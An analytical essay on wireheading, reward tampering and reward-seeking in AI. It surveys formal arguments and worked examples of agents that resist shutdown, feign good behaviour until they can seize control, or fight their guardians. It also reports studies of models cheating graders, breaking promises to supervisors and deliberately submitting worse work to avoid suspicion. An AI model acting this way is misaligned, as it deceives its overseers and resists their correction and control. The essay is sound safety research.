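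Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expects almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure their utility. But his chess example assumes that the machine's internal model correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning". If "winning" in the model means that the counter went up, then adding to the counter is winning. Omohundro's machine and the chess program with the faulty interface might play identically for years and differ only once both discover how to add to the counter directly.

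Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent (2011) is a less clear case. It has no direct access to the state of the world, so its utility function scores its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey argues that it won't change its utility function, for the same reason as the realistic agent. He calls sensors "slightly trickier", but if the agent tampers with one, evidence of the tampering becomes part of its history, and a properly designed utility function will then give little weight to that sensor's readings.

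Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also judged by observations, and it used the delusion box. Its goal depended only on observations, whereas Dewey's utility function also takes in the agent's actions, including any instructions it gave to the box. That is enough, in principle, to prevent the agent from gaining utility by faking its observations. But a "properly designed" function would take an enormous amount of work, because it would have to recognise every way of corrupting a sensor from the record of the agent's actions and observations.

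Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then apply its utility function to the state of that model. He compares this with how people think. When we deliberately alter our perceptions, we understand that the outside world hasn't changed, and many people avoid powerful drugs because they know the drugs would distort their judgement. Hibbard concedes that such an agent needs an accurate model, but he thinks that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

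Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world into the agent's sensors and everything else. If the utility function depends only on everything else, the state of the sensors doesn't affect utility, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting them. They also show that the argument fails if the utility function refers to the sensors, as it did for the robot with the camera.

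### Learning a goal from a reward the agent could forge

All these agents need someone to write down a utility function about the world, and nobody knows how to write one for a goal like making people happy. This is even harder if the agent's model of the world is a neural network its designers can't read. Rewards are much more convenient because a person can reward good results without defining them. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience while removing the incentive to wirehead. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function.

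An agent that treats reward as evidence of what is valuable can still have a reason to tamper with its sensor. Suppose a chess agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position is worth 0. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at +1. It would then take the reading as evidence that losing is worth +1, become certain of the second hypothesis, and value its defeat at 1, which is more than the 0 it would get from a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, an agent of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

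The added constraint compares two forecasts for a given state: the reward the agent expects to see, and the reward it expects the true utility function would give, based on its present beliefs about that function. When the agent loses with a working sensor, both forecasts give +1 a probability of 1/3. If it has fixed the sensor at +1, it is certain to see +1, but its beliefs about chess still give +1 a probability of only 1/3. The agent may take only actions for which the two forecasts match in every state that might result, so it may not forge the reward.

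Everitt and Hutter explain the principle using the example of a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, although seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door would violate the principle.

They prove that under the constraint, the value of an action a reduces to V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the probability, before the reward arrives, that u is the true utility function. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

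In the paper's toy simulation, an agent could choose among 20 states, each with a working sensor or one of three faulty ones. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. The constrained agent could choose only permitted actions, which left its sensor working under most settings.

The result assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensors work properly, that at least one action is permitted, and that the sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts them. The last assumption is needed because the constraint can miss a fault. For example, it would not detect a sensor stuck at 0 when the agent is in a position worth 0 under every hypothesis.

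The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in a few situations where the designers are sure its sensors work, and calculating its starting beliefs from those. Two such situations were enough in the simulation, which had only ten possible utility functions. They leave open what happens if none of the candidate functions fits, or if the two forecasts match only approximately. Their proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas an intelligence explosion would take many actions. They call their results a tentative starting point, which seems right.

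### How many mistakes a careful agent can afford

Yampolskiy accepts that most researchers expect an agent to avoid wireheading if it can predict the effects of changing itself, but he objects that no agent can predict them perfectly. Suppose an agent judges 99% of its proposed self-modifications correctly. Yampolskiy treats the other 1% as unsafe modifications. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

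He illustrates this with a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy replies that a real agent that finds a pill doesn't know what the pill does and can't work it out with certainty. This is a fair objection to the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes complete knowledge. But Gandhi can also refuse pills he doesn't understand. Some of the agent's mistakes will be to refuse changes that would have been fine, and in those cases it only misses an improvement.

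Counting trillions of decisions is also misleading, because hardly any of them are about self-modification. For example, a machine that considers a trillion chess positions hasn't had a trillion chances to corrupt its goal.

If each self-modification carries an independent 1% risk of error, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 modifications safely and about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. The outcome is different if errors come from a basic flaw that one design in a hundred has, and that design gets every modification wrong while the others get every one right. The average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of designs could modify themselves indefinitely without error.

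Independence could also help the agent, because the agent could check each modification several times. If each check misses 1% of bad changes and the checks fail independently, two checks miss one in 10,000 and five miss one in ten billion. Yampolskiy's argument works best if the checks on any one change share a blind spot, but the blind spots vary from change to change. This could well happen, for example if every check relies on the same flawed model of the agent's own code, but it is a much more specific assumption than that no agent is perfect.

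His argument also assumes that a mistake is permanent. This seems wrong for most mistakes. An agent that accidentally slows itself down still has its old goal, and therefore a reason to restore its earlier code. Mistakes that change an agent's goal are worse, because the agent will judge the change by its new goal and may not want to undo it. Something outside the agent would then have to restore it, as Lenat did for Eurisko. An agent that foresaw this danger could try each change on a copy first and keep the power to switch the copy off.

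The long-run risk of lasting damage depends on whether the risk from each modification falls as the agent improves. If every modification has the same risk, however small, damage is certain eventually. But if the first has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk can never exceed 2%. A more capable agent should be better at checking code, but the code it has to check will also be more complicated, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

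If Yampolskiy is right that self-modifying agents go wrong, wireheading is only one way they could do so. An error could also give an agent a broken planner, a strange new goal or no goal at all, and only some of these failures would stop it from becoming more capable. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI systems will keep their original goals, but a weaker reason to expect a limit on an intelligence explosion.

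### Parts that outgrow the whole

The theorems treat an agent as a single decision-maker with a single utility function. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has raised the case of an agent in which one part becomes more capable than the rest. Suppose the bug-repairing agent really wants to repair bugs, and it has a module that ranks its plans. It trains this module by scoring each ranking. If the module became better at planning than the rest of the agent, it might learn to get high scores by misleading the rest. The agent's utility function would be unchanged, but the agent would no longer be acting on it. Eurisko's rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries was a very primitive case of this.

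A realistic agent that foresaw this would refuse to build the module, or would limit what the module could do, since otherwise fewer bugs would get repaired. But it would have to predict the behaviour of something cleverer than itself, a problem human developers also face. The mathematics above doesn't settle whether it could. If the module did take over, we would have to repeat the ceiling argument for the module, which would require knowing whether it pursues its score or something in the world.

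### Goals that are hard to specify and hard to corrupt

Many people who worry about AI believe both that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goal and that an advanced AI would protect its goal from tampering. Critics argue that these beliefs are inconsistent. If designers can't make an AI care about happiness instead of smiles, the critics see no reason to expect that designers can make it care about fences instead of the pixels that depict them.

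Keeping a goal is much easier than choosing a good one. The realistic agent preserves whatever utility function it starts with, as the rock collector did when it avoided the user who would have corrected it. Yampolskiy imagines a machine that tries to make everyone happy, notices that happy people smile, and gives everyone plastic surgery so that they always smile. Its designers have failed badly, but its goal is still to put smiles on people's actual faces, and doctoring a photograph would not achieve that.

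The charge has some force, though, because designers have to specify whether a goal concerns the world or a signal, and rewards alone can't settle which it is. Everitt and Hutter note that a utility function equal to the observed reward will always fit the rewards an agent has seen, whether or not anyone tampered with them. No amount of this evidence can rule that function out, so a learning agent avoids it only if it starts out thinking it unlikely. A designer who trains an agent with rewards and does nothing else to specify its goal might therefore get an agent that satisfies premise 1.

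So the difficulty of specifying goals helps the ceiling argument only if designers end up with an agent that values its own signal, like the pixel-counting robot. An agent that values the wrong thing in the world, like the machine that wants smiles, has no use for a forged reward, and more intelligence would help it put smiles on billions of faces.

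## What an agent still needs after it controls its reward

The fourth premise of the ceiling argument is that a system has no use for more ability once it has altered its reward. Suppose the bug-repairing agent does value its score, and it types the largest number it can into the score file. Its owners will soon notice that it has stopped repairing bugs. They may restore the file or switch the agent off, and either would deprive it of later points. If the agent wants the highest total over its whole future, it still has to prevent both.

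Bostrom, whose paperclip story Bach was answering, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that had seized its reward could still use spare resources to prolong the reward or make it harder to interrupt. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists wireheading separately from "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment that serves its goal. If Bostrom is right, wireheading can lead to infrastructure profusion.

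Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was the critic who told Manheim that an AI might take over the universe to defend its hacked reward. He added that if the AI did not try to defend its reward, its builder would probably switch it off and try a different design. Hackable rewards would offer little protection in either case.

An agent might secure itself before it touches the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear that does tricks for fish. A cub has to perform, but a grown grizzly can take the fish from the trainer. An AI that seized its reward too early would lose it when its operators noticed, so it would have a reason to behave well until it could stop them from interfering. It would also need electricity and spare parts for as long as it wanted the reward to continue, and people currently supply both. If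 this is right, an AI that has never tampered with its reward may still intend to do so once it can keep control of it.

This argument doesn't assume that the agent desires power. The agent wants a high number in a file for a long time, and its owners can change the number. This is a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes. He objects that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and he sees no reason why intelligent machines would want to depose their masters.

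### How far ahead the agent looks

What a wireheaded agent still needs depends heavily on how much it cares about the distant future. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step, and there is a 1% chance at each step that its owners shut it down. If the discount factor is g, a reward t steps away is worth (0.99g)ᵗ now, because the agent discounts it by gᵗ and has a 0.99ᵗ chance of surviving to receive it. If the agent wireheads at once, its expected discounted total is 1 + 0.99g + (0.99g)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99g).

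The agent could instead spend 50 unrewarded steps removing the risk of shutdown and then wirehead safely. It has about a 60% chance of surviving those steps. The plan is worth (0.99g)⁵⁰/(1 − g).

A third plan is to spend ten steps on self-improvement first. If that made the agent capable enough to remove the risk in 20 steps instead of 50, it would start collecting its reward after 30 steps.

| Discount factor g | Wirehead at once | Remove the risk first | Improve itself, then remove the risk |
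|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 36.6 | 54.7 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 575 | 718 |

The short-sighted agent in the first row wireheads at once, as the ceiling argument implies. The far-sighted agent in the last row secures itself first, and becoming more capable lets it do so faster. The agent in the middle row would wirehead immediately with its present ability, but if it can improve itself, securing itself first is worth the delay. Premise 4 is therefore false for the last two agents. Both value only reward and can have it at any time, yet they still have a reason to become more intelligent.

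Whether an agent is far-sighted enough depends on how long the job takes. An agent with a discount factor of g = 0.999 puts most of its weight on rewards in the next 1,000 steps. If a step lasts a second, that is about 17 minutes, which might be long enough to lock its owners out of a computer but not to take over an electricity grid. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that maximises its reward until the end of time, though it mentions that rewards may be discounted. Its conclusion holds only if the discount factor is extremely close to 1 or the agent can act very quickly.

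The example favours idleness by assuming that the agent receives no reward while it secures itself. Typing a number into a file takes a minute, so a real agent might collect its reward and work on its defences at the same time. Even with g = 0.95, doing both is worth about 17.0, against 16.8 for wireheading alone. Almost any loss of reward from acting would cancel that gain.

The example also assumes an agent that plans. A system that improves only through training may stop improving, however much it would benefit from a longer future, and Manheim's version of the argument is strongest for such systems. Africa and Ting's training program, for example, changes a system only when its reward differs from the running average. Once the system has fixed its reward at 1, the average rises to 1 too, and training no longer changes it. The system can't learn from being switched off either, because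 nobody trains it afterwards.

### The assumptions behind a takeover

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) gives the most careful version of the argument from protecting the reward. The agent in the paper has to learn what produces its reward. Suppose it has been rewarded for winning chess games on a computer. Everything it has seen fits equally well with the hypothesis that winning produces the reward and the hypothesis that the reward comes from the memory cell where the computer records the result. The agent can test which is true by changing the cell without winning a game. If the reward still arrives, the agent no longer needs to win at chess to get it.

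The argument rests on six assumptions. The right-hand column gives ways in which each might fail, most of which Cohen has discussed himself.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. | The agent does its task without asking where reward comes from. |
| 2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | Its designers keep it close to imitating people, or make it very pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. |
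| 3. It probably has no strong bias against the memory-cell hypothesis. | It has only ever dealt with chess boards, so a world made of chess is the simpler theory. |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply. | It cares about such a short period that a test would use up much of it, or it has stopped learning. |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. | It works in a sealed room with its operator inside. |
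| 6. It can probably beat a weaker agent in any contest that it is possible to win. | Nobody ever builds an agent that capable. |

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would tamper with its reward, and the last two imply that this tampering would bring it into conflict with people. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), describes a similar outcome, in which an agent neutralises every intelligent threat to its control and then gives itself maximal reward.

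Critics have mostly attacked the first assumption, or what Cohen takes it to imply. They argue that an agent clever enough to understand where its reward comes from may not want the reward. One critic gives the example of a monk who knows narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he wants.

Cohen replies by describing an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must try to find out what produces reward in each game and then do that. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere. He adds that the agent's deeper motive doesn't matter, because an agent that pursues reward will behave the same way whatever its reason. But the motive does seem to matter once an agent can edit the score. As with Omohundro's chess machine, an agent that wants points and one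 that wants to play well behave alike only until then.

Cohen was much more confident in this assumption than in some of the others. In estimates he deliberately made optimistic about human survival, he gave a 10% chance that it would fail for at least 5% of the relevant agents, and a 40% chance that the second assumption would fail for at least 40% of them. The second and fourth assumptions also depend heavily on what developers choose to build. As the discounting example suggests, an agent that cares only about the next few minutes violates the fourth assumption.

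The paper is about agents that could take over the world if they tried. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to be able to do that. But if a far-sighted agent at human level can't take over, that gives it a reason to become more capable.

### When the reward has a maximum

An agent with no limit on its reward can always use more resources. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts all the matter in the universe into memory so that it can store a larger number. Each added binary digit doubles the largest number it can store, so it never finishes wireheading.

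An unlimited reward also gives an agent reason to take gambles it will probably lose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a hypothetical agent that reads its reward function from an input terminal. It can make ten more paperclips or enter a new function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If people guard the terminal and the agent has only a 1% chance of beating them, it will still fight them, because 1% of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is 10⁹⁹⁹⁸.

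A cap on the reward removes this reason to gamble. If the far-sighted agent, with g = 0.999, already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step from its developers but faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, its future is worth about 91. Fighting immediately for complete safety would be worth 1,000 if it won and 0 if it lost. With a 1% chance of winning, fighting is worth only 10, so the agent doesn't fight. It fights only if its chance of winning is above about 9%.

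If the developers cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, the agent's future is worth about 500 and it needs a 50% chance of winning before it will fight. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that failing to satisfy such preferences needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. A far-sighted agent would want both a full reward and assurance that it could keep it, and developers can't give much assurance without giving up some of their freedom to switch the agent off.

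A cap on reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever stop. Bostrom's example is an AI that has only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it could still count them again, build better instruments to inspect them, or build a better computer to check its reasoning. Each of these would make the AI slightly more certain that there are ten, while stopping would do nothing for its goal. Similarly, an agent whose reward is already at the maximum can try to make the reward more certain to stay there.

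But the agent gains less from each further reduction in risk. With g = 0.999, its future is worth about 909 steps of reward when the risk of shutdown is 0.01% per step, 990 when it is 0.001%, and 1,000 when there is no risk. At 0.001%, the agent would give up fewer than ten steps of reward to become perfectly safe. If more security requires a larger sacrifice, it stops. It therefore matters a lot whether an agent has to sacrifice anything to act. Bostrom's paperclip maker sacrifices nothing, so any gain in certainty is enough reason for it to act.

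Designers could also tell an agent what level of certainty is good enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests between 89% and 95%. An agent that needed only 95% confidence in its reward could stop there, but it wouldn't have to. A plan that took over the power supply might also reach 95%, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a less drastic one.

### Believing in safety instead of being safe

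Another participant in the discussion of Manheim's argument suggested that the agent had a much easier option than taking over the universe. It could alter its own forecasts to predict a 100% chance of survival. He asked why an agent that was going to wirehead would stop before changing its forecasts too.

Wei Dai answered that it is easy to build an AI that wouldn't do this, because the AI only has to judge the change by its present forecasts. Suppose the far-sighted agent considers wireheading immediately and also making itself certain that it will survive. After the change, it would value its future at 1,000. But it now forecasts a 1% chance that its owners will shut it down at each step, so it values the plan at 91. It values removing the real risk at 575, so it prefers to do that.

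This resembles the reason the realistic agent keeps its utility function, but it doesn't stop a reward maximiser from tampering with its reward. Such an agent evaluates an action by the rewards it will receive if it takes that action. Seizing the source of its reward increases those rewards, while changing its forecasts increases only its predictions.

The other participant accepted this for an agent that seizes an outside source of reward, such as the robot holding a blue screen in front of its camera, but he had in mind an agent that rewrites itself. If the robot changed the part of its program that judges its plans, so that every plan scored the same large number, it would have no reason to care about the rest of the world and might not resist being switched off. A far-sighted agent that understood what it was about to do could protect itself first. But an agent that didn't realise it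 was part of the world it was changing might rewrite itself this way by accident, and the ceiling argument would then hold for it.

For some agents, false beliefs are also rewarding in themselves. Tomasik describes animals that get part of their reward from what they expect to happen, such as relief at believing they are safe from predators. An AI built like this would gain reward by deceiving itself. But real safety would bring the same relief for longer, so the temptation is strongest for an agent that doesn't look far ahead.

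### A helper that stays awake

An agent could also arrange for something else to guard its reward. In one scenario from the same discussion, an AI wants only to maximise the current in a particular wire. Before it can modify itself, it gets the chance to program another computer, and it writes a second AI that cares about the current in that same wire. The first AI then wrecks itself by running a high current through its circuits. Its developers throw away the burnt boards, and the second AI takes them out of the bin and uses every resource it can reach to protect and power them.

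The helper's goal makes this case awkward for the ceiling argument. If the first AI built a helper that valued its own reward, the helper might wirehead too and stop guarding the wire. The first AI would do better to build one that valued something outside itself, the current in that wire. Like the robot that paints fences blue, this helper would gain nothing from a forged signal. The first AI would also have a reason to let the helper improve itself, since a more capable helper would guard the wire better. The first AI would stop growing, but the helper would keep growing in its place, which makes premise 5 false as well as premise 4.

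The first AI has to foresee all this and be able to give another system a goal reliably, which human developers can't yet do. A helper with the wrong goal might be more dangerous to the first AI than its owners were. A cautious agent might therefore prefer to stay active and do the guarding itself.

### Which agents stop

The agents most likely to stop growing after they control their reward are those that don't look far enough ahead to benefit from protecting it, those that change only through training, and those that damage their own ability to judge plans. An agent that can't do anything to prevent being switched off, now or later, gains nothing by trying to protect its reward. A far-sighted agent that can plan and expects others to interfere has a reason to keep growing.

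How capable the agent becomes depends on what threatens it. If people are the main threat, it needs to be able to outwit or overpower them, which probably requires more than human ability in at least some fields. If rival AIs are also improving, it has to keep up with them. It might eventually reach a point where more ability adds too little security to be worth pursuing, but there is no reason to expect that point to be near human ability.

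An idle agent can also be dangerous. The short-sighted agent with g = 0.95 wireheads at once and ignores a 1% risk of shutdown. Suppose that, after it has been idle for months, an engineer tries to shut it down. If the agent does nothing, it gets one last reward, worth 1. If it can block her by giving up one step of reward, it can then go back to collecting reward, which is worth almost 16. It therefore resists, because blocking her is worth more than doing nothing.

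## Whether trained AI systems seek reward, and what they do when they find a shortcut

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI to seek reward, but developers can't define what a language model seeks. Whether the ceiling argument's first premise holds for a language model therefore depends on what its training produces.

### Why rewards need not create a desire for reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning probably won't produce systems that care mainly about reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both.

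One of Turner's examples is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, perhaps that it would be fun to see friends or that the pizza shop was nearby. Because those thoughts weren't about reward, the person becomes keener on pizza and friends. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would become a little more interested in reward itself. Turner accepts that people and AIs could become reward optimisers this way, but he sees no reason to expect it by default.

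He also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that recognise trash and steer the robot towards the can. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training hasn't strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed, so it has no motive to press it. If it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can predict that a robot devoted to the button would clear no trash. The realistic agent keeps its utility function for much the same reason.

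Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. A desire for reward and a desire for red things would both lead the robot to the goal, so training would select equally for either. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people who care only about that.

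Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have been proven to lead an agent to the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that don't hold outside simple problems. If those conditions held, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the far side of the world would eventually draw every learner to it. A real agent won't collect the experience that the proofs require, because trying every action at least once would quickly destroy it.

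In 2023 Turner added a note to clarify that the essay applies only to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Even so, *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Why training might select reward-seekers anyway

One commenter on Turner's essay replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should push it towards seeking reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward perfectly matched task completion, which he called an extremely strong condition.

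An example with invented numbers shows how much the match between the tests and the company's goal matters. Suppose the bug-repairing agent can aim either at repairing bugs or at passing the company's tests. The tests reward what the company wants on 95 bugs out of 100 and something else on the other five. Aiming at repairs earns 95 points, and aiming at the tests earns 100. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds that the agent aims at the tests by the ratio of the two rewards, 100/95.

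If the agent starts by aiming at the tests 1% of the time, it reaches 50% after about 90 rounds. If it starts at one time in a million, it needs only about 270 rounds. With tests that are wrong about one bug in 1,000, going from 1% to 50% takes about 4,600 rounds, and with perfect tests the share never changes. A rare habit can therefore become common quickly if the tests are often wrong, but only if the agent has the habit to begin with.

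Turner originally doubted that reinforcement learning would make AI systems seek reward. He expected them to acquire other goals before they had any thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. He has since given up this part of his argument, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

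Real training is also much more complicated than multiplying odds. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted in the same discussion that a system's first rewards are consistent with both a desire to finish tasks and a desire for reward, so it could acquire either or both. He added that other parts of the training algorithm can favour an approach that earns slightly less reward.

According to the general selection argument in *Physics of RL*, any pattern of thinking that correlates with high reward becomes more common during training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* calls such a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions expected to lead to some result. A system can have a motivation in this sense without having a coherent long-term goal. Reward-seeking is a plausible motivation for training to select because it is simple and reaches high reward without unnecessary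 steps of reasoning. But according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the assumptions that make it plausible also make several similar motivations plausible. So selection could work as Turner's critics expect and still produce something other than a reward-seeker.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the score rewards what developers intended, a model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that tries to do what they intended, so it is hard to tell the two apart by watching them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic evaluator that scores their outputs. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

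They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. If the model follows its grader, the first copy should be less honest than the second, and if it follows its developers, the second should be less honest than the first. They used documents because a model that read about the grader's preferences in its instructions might suspect a test. (GPT-5.5 did exactly this in one of their transcripts, and wrote the code that the user wanted.)

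In the task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. The researchers tested checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78.

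A similar trend appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short coding tasks it identified the correct party each time.

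This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model try to satisfy its grader, and it counts against the most confident reading of Turner's essay. But it doesn't show that o3 was a reward optimiser in his sense. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task may be trying to finish the task rather than to get reward. The researchers also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. And the results come from coding tasks, using checkpoints without the safety training developers normally add before release.

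One of the o3 transcripts comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number. The model could also see a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. The researchers say they picked such transcripts for their clarity, so this one shows only that a model can behave this way.

### What cheating teaches, and how often models cheat

A model can also hack rewards without seeking them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip every difficult test, which it might do out of habit without ever reasoning about reward. Turner thinks most of the reward hacking people have found in language models is roughly of this kind, in which the model finds an unintended way to satisfy the specification but doesn't seek reward for its own sake.

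But learning to hack rewards may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. According to Højmark and colleagues, two studies from 2025, including one published in November by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Wording the training prompts so that the hack no longer conflicts with the instructions partly helps, though the model may still generalise badly.

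Højmark and colleagues found something similar when they tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. When the model chose between coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86, even though the choice has nothing to do with cheating. Kimi K2.5, a second model with weaker hacking habits, changed far less. The models carried what they had learned about graders into new tasks, which does not resemble a system that gets its reward and loses interest in everything else.

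How often models cheat depends heavily on the test. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, and reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, since the tests offered unusual temptations to models that hadn't had safety training. For released models, Højmark and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

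Misunderstanding the task isn't usually why models cheat. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded from models' written reasoning that they knew users didn't want them to cheat and did it anyway. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cheating still takes some thought if a model has to avoid being caught.

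### Shortcuts that cost nothing

The shortcut was much easier for Africa and Ting's language models, which only had to write down a high grade. Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position should always take the shortcut. If the shortcut gives the maximum reward of 1 and honest work gives at most R, which is less than 1, then taking the shortcut now is better by at least 1 − R, however heavily the agent weights future reward. A model that earned 0.20 per summary through honest work would gain 0.80 on each one by taking the shortcut. The proof assumes that the shortcut is always available and never leads to a later penalty, which was true in their experiment.

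Africa and Ting tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks, and the models inflated the grades they gave themselves most on the summaries. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, they overrated themselves by only about 0.20 if the grade set the reward, and hardly at all if it didn't. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make the guaranteed reward from a high self-grade more attractive early in training.

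Mistral-7B still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat wireheading and honest work as additive sources of reward. But in this condition a correct answer brought no reward by itself. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do the arithmetic and training did not discourage correct answers.

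Neither model needed to seek reward for any of this to happen. Each would sometimes have written a high grade anyway, and training made high grades more common, as Turner describes. We would learn more about the models' goals by moving the reward elsewhere and seeing whether they looked for it.

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* were far simpler. They moved around a small grid, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned almost 1 point if they were quick. To help them learn, Chase Metoyer, who ran the experiment, gave them three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The total drive, D, was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned however much D fell or lost however much it rose.

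An agent can earn only a limited reward by satisfying needs like these. Over T steps it earns (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T). The middle terms cancel, leaving D₀ − D_T, which is at most 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents a reset action that set all three needs to zero at once. The reset couldn't raise this limit, so an agent that never reached the goal could still earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sample layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal.

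The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which required unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none with it. The agents that failed the first task earned a reward of about 0.7, less than half of what was available. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of attempts.

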